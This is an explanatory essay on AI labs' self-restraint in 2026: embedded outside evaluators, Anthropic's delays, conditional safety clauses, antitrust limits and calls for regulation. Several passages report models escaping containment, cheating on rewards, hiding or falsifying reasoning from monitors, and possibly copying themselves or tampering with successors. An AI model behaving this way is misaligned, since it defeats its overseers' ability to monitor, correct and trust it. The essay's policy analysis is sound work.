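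Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access and announced the first arrangement on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic's work. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

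That right mattered within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they could help competing developers move faster.

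If so, competition between the labs limits what the public can learn even when a company gives outsiders access. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. They wouldn't know that if Anthropic had just published an edited report. But they still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

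OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering METR, Apollo, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which examines their inner workings). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

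These assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work an essential part of the agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo will be unable to reach a firm conclusion.

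OpenAI's decision to admit assessors is one of the clearer cases of one lab's restraint affecting another. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman promised employee-level access in response to Anthropic's promise. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but thought its agreements with them fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting the White House Accord, which had by then asked every signatory for an outside auditor or evaluator. The Accord may therefore explain why OpenAI signed any agreements, and their weaker terms suggest that Anthropic's example had a limited effect.

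As far as the published terms show, none of the evaluators can veto a release. But they could change a release by finding a fault that the company would have to explain in public. It is too early to know whether their presence will make officials less likely to intervene.

### OpenAI's safety cases and release reviews

OpenAI's stricter internal reviews can directly stop a model. The company now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It also prepares safety cases for some training runs. An OpenAI spokesperson said the new requirements could slow releases (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The requirements probably already did so in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

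An outsider would need access to the training system to check the safety case that describes it. The September escape showed why access matters by disproving one of the assumptions in OpenAI's safety case. Because the case was written down, the mistake was at least easy to identify. An evaluator who reads a case before training starts could try to disprove its assumptions, which would be more useful than reading about them afterward.

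Despite these reviews, OpenAI had to sign the Accord under government pressure. But officials did not order it to withdraw a model after either escape. They may have been satisfied with what the company was doing, or seen little reason to restrict products that had not caused most of the trouble.

### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says the delay is mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

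The delay was one of several changes Anthropic made. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to work on alignment, security and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

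Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. Some news reports confused this pause on finished models with the six-week delay in pretraining a future model. Customers probably won't notice the pretraining delay before the spring of 2027. Amodei did not name the delayed launches, so it is unclear whether Fable 5.2 was one of them.

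Six weeks is close to the 44 days that usually separate Anthropic's flagships, so the delay could set the company back by about one launch. The setback could also be much smaller. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computing power for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Ruling that out would require the company's training schedule from before the decision, which the METR team might be able to see.

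The 14-day wait is more unusual. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for two weeks in research meant to improve future models. The wait is intended to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

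Anthropic can keep using its previous model during those two weeks, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given. The more the new model improves on the old one, the more Anthropic loses by waiting and the more useful a pause would be. Amodei called the two-week wait an experiment that might grow longer. Parekh (2026) noted in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic also decides which of its models advance the frontier, so it could make the rule nearly meaningless by choosing a narrow definition.

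### Why Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic says its motive is safety, and the best evidence for this is that it moved senior researchers. A company that cared only about appearances could have announced a delay without disrupting its strongest capability teams. Outsiders know about the transfers only from Amodei, but hundreds of employees would know if he had invented them. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that someone would report a fake pause after such a public statement.

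The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seemed to, because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. In the release rule, c falls when rivals wait too. Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose US leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Google may have benefited most. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap.

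Investors did not seem worried. Parekh relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, after falling below their $83 offering price the week before. One morning's trading can have many causes, but this rise doesn't support the idea that shareholders punish a lab for waiting. The announcement came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, when a reputation for caution could help it with large customers and investors.

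Amodei is open about using restraint to recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices force others to match them. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this.

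That would give a lab a commercial reason to be careful even if no regulator were watching. But the evidence is mostly Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worried that candidates might mention a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about its importance. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's standards are still too low, as Mowshowitz believes, rivals could match them and everyone would reach dangerous systems sooner.

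The desire to avoid a law is the weakest explanation for Anthropic's behavior. The companies that Maxwell and colleagues describe restrain themselves so that nobody will bother to regulate them, but Amodei used the same essay to ask Congress for regulation. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to minimize its obligations would have asked for the opposite.

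Anthropic could still gain from the kind of law it wants, because its rivals would face most of the new costs if Congress required what Anthropic already does. Amodei acknowledged in September that the company's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit. Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill would be a good test of that accusation, which would look weaker if the company supported requirements much stricter than its own practices, such as the longer wait Amodei proposed, and stronger if it tried to shorten the wait to 14 days.

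Anthropic is more plausibly trying to avoid another sudden order than to avoid all regulation. After June, it knew that a weakness in its safeguards could lead the government to force its best model off the market in an afternoon. Pausing releases until its misuse classifiers improve is a sensible response to that risk, whether or not the company believes the models are dangerous. The six-week delay fits this motive less well, because officials had not threatened anyone over pretraining.

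### When a warning invites intervention

A company that limits its own model usually has to explain why, and the explanation can alarm the people the company wants to reassure. Anthropic reduced the danger by limiting Mythos Preview, but its warnings about the model made all similar models look more dangerous. In the theory's terms, restraint raises x and a warning raises v. If a warning raised v from 100 to 140 in the quiet year, companies would have to deliver 57 percent of the law's benefits to prevent the law, instead of 40 percent.

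Officials judged other models against Mythos in June, and David Sacks blamed Amodei for alarming Washington. Futurism reported that administration figures had accused Amodei of fear-mongering long before that. Some critics thought Anthropic exaggerated the danger, while others took its warnings as a reason to restrict it. Sacks at times seemed to hold both views.

Other labs could have concluded that they should say less about their models' most dangerous abilities. If officials learn of a danger mainly through a company's own disclosure, a company that stays quiet may get its product to market first. But silence has become riskier because government testers can find the same abilities themselves. It can also make an accident look worse, as OpenAI learned when Australia's government heard about the Medicare breach months late.

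OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that a warning need not lead to an order. OpenAI announced that the model had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking, but the government did not stop the launch. One difference is that OpenAI gave businesses access first, while Anthropic had spent two months explaining why the public couldn't have Mythos and then sold the public a model with the same underlying abilities and new safeguards. Officials had also had three months to get used to such models. A company may be able to warn officials safely if its next release does not appear to contradict the warning.

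### Models that stay inside the company

By November some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go further and never release the strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate, who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their best internal models, which were far more powerful than anything on sale and had proved difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. People at both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought they should stop training new ones altogether.

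Their concerns were partly technical. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Mills's sources said the most advanced models were also hiding their reasoning from their monitors or writing misleading versions of it. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Insiders disagreed about whether researchers could solve these problems. Several also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

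Two dozen sources can't show how common these views are in companies with thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But they described a real choice, and Anthropic confirmed part of their account six days later, when it announced that it had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Withholding a model keeps it out of reach of outside criminals, so they can't jailbreak it. It would have avoided the dispute over Fable 5. It offers much less protection against a model that acts on its own, because staff still give the model tools, computing power and sometimes a route to the internet. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. OpenAI had never meant to release the model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Apollo warns that an unreleased model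 could also run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.

A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model too, which is why Anthropic gave security as a reason for its delay. With no customers using the model, fewer people outside the company can notice its faults.

Withholding a model can also speed up the race. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and a model that can do that can presumably help design its successors. A lab that keeps such a model to itself loses sales but gains a research tool its competitors don't have. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safer when competitors can't see how far ahead a lab is, but real labs that suspect a rival has a hidden lead might hurry to catch up.

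Some of Mills's sources favored a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and sell products built with them for business, science and mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits and the companies would still earn money, but a few companies would decide who benefits from the best AI. Officials who objected in June to Anthropic's choice of partners would probably not accept that for long.

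## Promises that depend on rivals, and calls for common rules

A lab can keep its best model in-house or put off training the next one, but it can't make its rivals do the same. OpenAI and Google did not have to wait when Anthropic postponed pretraining in November. Labs have responded by making some of their safety promises depend on what competitors do and by asking for rules that would bind everyone.

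### Why one lab's restraint may achieve little

A careful lab that delays a release can lose sales without making anyone safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three labs are each about to release a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a severe accident. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 5.9 percent. If one lab waits and halves its risk, the total falls to 4.9 percent. But if its customers move to the other two labs, and the heavier use raises each of their risks to 2.5 percent, the total returns to 5.9 percent. If all three labs wait and halve their risks, the total falls to 3 percent.

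Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that a lab that stops can lose influence as well as sales. It argues that if responsible developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developers that paused could no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

This argument is weaker when the delay is short, because the lab loses little influence, and when the lab is in the lead. A leader can reduce the danger by pausing alone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's race model, and Anthropic led the rankings for most of the summer and autumn of 2026.

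### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, did not depend on rivals. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that promise with two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever others do, and one of more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following alone.

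Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and by the time a longer laboratory study was finished, stronger models were available. Second, the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

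The last reason is the strongest, because a promise to do the impossible amounts to a promise to stop. The ambiguity of the tests is a reason to improve them and has little to do with competitors. Competition clearly mattered, though. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

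Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals overtook it. It therefore withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether Anthropic would keep it. In April it added that it might still pause in cases the policy does not cover, and in November it slowed down without waiting for its rivals. The new policy allows such restraint but does not guarantee it.

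### The clauses on competitors

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause's critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks.

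Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide whether to accept internal safety recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The people who would judge whether a rival had changed the risks are therefore also responsible for the company's sales. The clause on rivals may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But on September 1, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it explained Astra's rating.

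Google has no separate clause on competitors, but its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets it consider them when assessing risk. If a model could help people do serious harm, Google may take into account the abilities and safeguards that other public models already have. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. Google can also accept a level of security for its model weights because others use the same level for similar models.

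By contrast, Anthropic's clauses mostly commit it to do more in certain circumstances. The table compares the three companies' terms, using Anthropic's July 8 version and Google's April 17 version.

| Company | What the rival does | What the company promises or permits itself | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements | Must announce the change and stay more protective |
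| Google | Offers a similar model with few safeguards | May count its own release as adding little risk | Must still judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| Anthropic | Is clearly not close to a "highly capable" model when Anthropic has one or soon will | Will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | Can show strong safety, as can every other competitor with such a model | Will match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary | Needs strong evidence about all of them |
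| Anthropic | Adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Will make a significant effort to match it | No promise to delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if better chips and methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, they would have to make it 81 times more effective.

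These definitions became important in the autumn, when Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, but neither of the promises to delay clearly applied. Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no rival was close, since OpenAI was usually only months behind, or strong evidence that every rival was safe so soon after OpenAI's September escape.

The policy therefore requires the least of Anthropic when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is also when Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in such cases, but outsiders can't hold it to a promise to consider pausing.

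### How one lab's promise affects another's

Conditional promises can weaken each other, but a requirement to stay safer than the rival limits this effect, provided both companies measure safety the same way. Suppose OpenAI is at 8 on an invented safety scale from 0 to 10, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 5. OpenAI's clause would let it fall to 6 but not to 5. If the rival had the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's move to go lower, because OpenAI would still be the more protective of the two.

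Google's reasoning about added risk has no such floor beyond the company's own judgment of what is acceptable. Once two similar models with weak safeguards are on sale, each developer can argue that fixing its own model would achieve little because the other's is still available. Both can be right, yet the public would be much safer if both fixed their models. Google recognizes this problem in the same document, saying that some safeguards protect society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection."

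The same kind of promise can also keep standards high. If OpenAI and Google could both show that their most capable models were safe, Anthropic would have to match them or wait. Each lab could then be careful because it expected the others to be careful too. But Anthropic's promise covers all competitors that have such a model or soon will, so a single careless lab, even one in China, would release Anthropic from it.

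Both kinds of clause depend on what labs can find out about each other. If a company wrongly thinks a rival has cut its safeguards, it may cut its own, and the rival may then respond to that real cut. Embedded evaluators could prevent some of these mistakes if they were free to report that a company had kept its safeguards.

### The race to the top

Amodei answers the fear of being overtaken with a "race to the top", in which a careful company raises its rivals' standards. Recruiting is one part of this. Amodei also expects other companies to copy safety techniques once a lab publishes them, and detailed public risk reports to help society oversee the industry. He says the race to the top does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

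There is some evidence that one lab's safety measures can lead others to follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and California and New York later required large developers to publish such frameworks. OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But publishing a policy or admitting evaluators burdens a lab much less than delaying a model, so these examples don't show that a rival would copy a long pause.

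Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic builds frontier models to gain influence, it pushes its competitors to build stronger models as well as to adopt its safety practices. He has a low opinion of those practices, so he doesn't think the influence is worth the added competition. He also cites Amodei's admission that a company can influence others without being in first place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and still set an example.

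But a lab that fell far behind would have less influence and no frontier safety problems to study. Whether Anthropic should slow down depends on how much influence it would lose compared with how much its rivals would slow in response. Neither he nor Mowshowitz has measured this. The November delay offers a partial test. If OpenAI or Google also adopts a waiting period in 2027, Anthropic's example will have worked, even though Anthropic gave up some speed to set it.

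### Calls to slow down together

Employees called for a joint approach before their chief executives did. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 people working at labs including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in July, one of several earlier calls that OpenAI's later proposal built on. Support from staff at competing labs matters because they can see their own companies' training methods and are hard to replace if they leave.

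Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12, and Altman replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). xAI's Elon Musk also endorsed the idea. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis was more cautious, and the White House pushed back, according to Goertzel (2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*).

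None of these endorsements set a date or a limit, and all three main labs released new models later that month. Altman also told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, called for common measurements and incident reports, with the United States taking the lead.

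A company gives up almost nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down if it expects no deal to follow. But the statements still had some value if labs race partly because they expect their rivals to, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A public statement can change that expectation a little, though a delay that others can check would change it more.

### What competitors may not agree on

The labs could not simply agree on a slower release schedule, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of their benefits, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to release no new flagship models before March would look a lot like an agreement to limit output,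 and a shared ceiling on their models' capabilities would limit the quality of what they sell.

A safety motive might not protect labs from antitrust law if they agree to delay releases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful and left such policy choices to Congress. Competitors that meet to agree on delaying a dangerous product could also agree to delay a useful safeguard. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major US carmakers for agreeing to hold back competition in pollution controls, and they settled.

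Labs have more freedom to exchange information about jailbreaks, write testing standards or lobby together for a law, even one that would slow them all down. Each can also decide on its own to wait. The law is less clear about a public offer to wait if a rival does. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using an earnings call to propose terms for ending a price war with its only competitor. A promise about safeguards is very different from one about prices, but a lab's lawyers would probably worry about an offer that named release dates.

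In September Amodei described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. That support would have to be formal, since White House encouragement alone would not protect the labs from antitrust liability. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity just because officials had known of their scheme and tolerated it.

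The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter that it does not intend to challenge their plan, but customers and competitors could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress could also create an exemption or, more simply, order every lab to wait, so that the labs would need no agreement.

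### What the companies asked for

Before Commerce used its own power against his company, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, already online on June 10, proposed treating frontier models somewhat like airplanes. Outside testers would examine every model trained with computing power above a certain amount for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

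Two days later, officials issued the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They used the kind of power he wanted them to have, but without the protections he had proposed, including an outside assessment beforehand. A rival might conclude that asking for such a power is unwise. It could equally conclude that officials will intervene anyway, and that a law with clear procedures would be safer for a company than no law.

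Hassabis has favored a standards body. Such a body could update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law, but companies can misuse it. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from antitrust liability. A body for AI would need members who do not work for the labs and a way to penalize companies that ignore its standards.

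By November 30 Amodei wanted a broader law. He set out five principles, several of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models.
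- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A lab would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
- The pace of development would depend on safety, so that officials could block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

In June he had wanted officials to have the power to block releases, and he now wanted that power to cover training and internal use too. The change fits the summer's worst accident, which came from a model OpenAI never meant to sell.

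The waiting period is unusual because a lab could sell a new model the day it was ready and still be barred from using it for research. The weekly cost of waiting, c, in the release rule would hardly change, which makes the idea easier for companies to accept than a ban on releases. It would be harder to enforce than a ban, because inspectors would have to check what thousands of employees were using the model for.

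OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each capability threshold, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind.

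OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N words or word fragments that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Perplexity is hard to dispute if every lab uses the same text and adjusts for differences in how models divide words. But it mainly reflects pretraining, and reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss the abilities that worried officials in June.

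OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the proposal, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That describes the text fairly, since it would not have stopped any model yet built. Still, a common measure is a necessary first step, and OpenAI had already published its own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, reported that Anthropic published comparable figures on December 4. Mowshowitz thought perplexity could help with pacing as one of several measures.

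Both companies' proposals would make progress past a threshold depend on safeguards. Amodei's is closer to a bill, with a specific waiting period and a government veto. OpenAI's begins with an agreement among labs, which would face the antitrust problem unless the government took part. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected a potentially chilly response from the White House to AI legislation.

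### Whether the rules would protect the companies from competition

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Such a strategy could work in economic theory. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. The competitors then sell less or charge more, which lets the company raise its own prices. It gains if its price rises by more than its average cost.

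Suppose a rule requiring testing and audits cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was on pace for about $32.6 billion a year, so the rule would cost it 0.15 percent of its revenue. A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay 10 percent. If the rule drove a few such developers out of the market and let Anthropic charge even 0.2 percent more, Anthropic would gain more than the rule cost it. Its executives could sincerely believe in both the danger and the rule while getting richer from it, which would make their self-interest hard for anyone, including them, to detect.

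Amodei replied to Sacks that month that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that California's SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. His June proposal also applies only above a threshold of computing power. OpenAI and Google, the rivals that most affect Anthropic's sales, could pay for audits as easily as Anthropic could. The rules would therefore do little to protect Anthropic from them, though they might protect all three companies from a new competitor.

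The waiting period doesn't fit the theory well. It would most affect the lab whose new model was most useful for research, which could well have been Anthropic in late 2026. Expensive testing requirements fit the theory better, especially if they apply to small companies. A fixed threshold would cover more newcomers every year, but one that rose with the cost of frontier training would spare them.

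Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei's self-interest but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Sacks, arguing that the industry can't restrain itself. He observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. When Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, Karpf answered that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a strong objection to voluntary promises, but it also supports the binding law that Amodei now favors.

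### China and the length of a slowdown

The most common argument against any American slowdown is that Chinese developers would catch up. Amodei partly accepts this argument. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States can still slow down if it restricts China's access to advanced chips, and he supports three bills in Congress that would do this, according to Mowshowitz.

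How much time that leaves depends on the American lead. The best open models, many of them Chinese, trail by an estimated three to nine months. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimates that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The US could absorb such a delay with a nine-month lead, but might not with a lead of only three months.

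Anthropic's voluntary measures would use up much less of the lead. Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait, if a lab kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. It estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly understates this effect.

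The AI Futures Project considers all these measures too short. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. No plausible American lead is that long, so a slowdown in the United States alone would end with either the safety problem unsolved or China ahead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

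Lifland also doubts that officials could judge safety well enough to decide which models to block. His group would rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without judging whether a model is safe. He still thinks the government should have the power to block models, since the alternative is to let companies weigh the risks of their own products.

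He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. If Amodei is right, a moderate slowdown combined with chip controls could be enough. If the work takes a decade, neither country could safely win the race, so the Chinese lead that opponents of regulation fear becomes a reason for a treaty. The US and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a treaty would need inspections that both accept.

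### The joint statement on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they could cooperate quickly on a specific danger. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

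Each company had a strong reason to go along. Both had found weaknesses, so neither could protect the public by keeping quiet if the other published. A rushed announcement could also have harmed the banks and cloud services that both depend on. The antitrust risk was small, because security researchers routinely withhold the details of a flaw until others can repair it, and a company's promise to upgrade its own encryption does not deprive customers of a better model.

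A joint slowdown would require much more of them. A lab that keeps a method secret loses some prestige, but one that delays a flagship model can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. A lab would also notice immediately if its rival published an attack, but might take months to discover that the rival had secretly continued a training run. Only two labs had signed the statement. Since two labs had found such weaknesses independently, Google or a Chinese developer could find them too, and neither had promised to keep the method secret.
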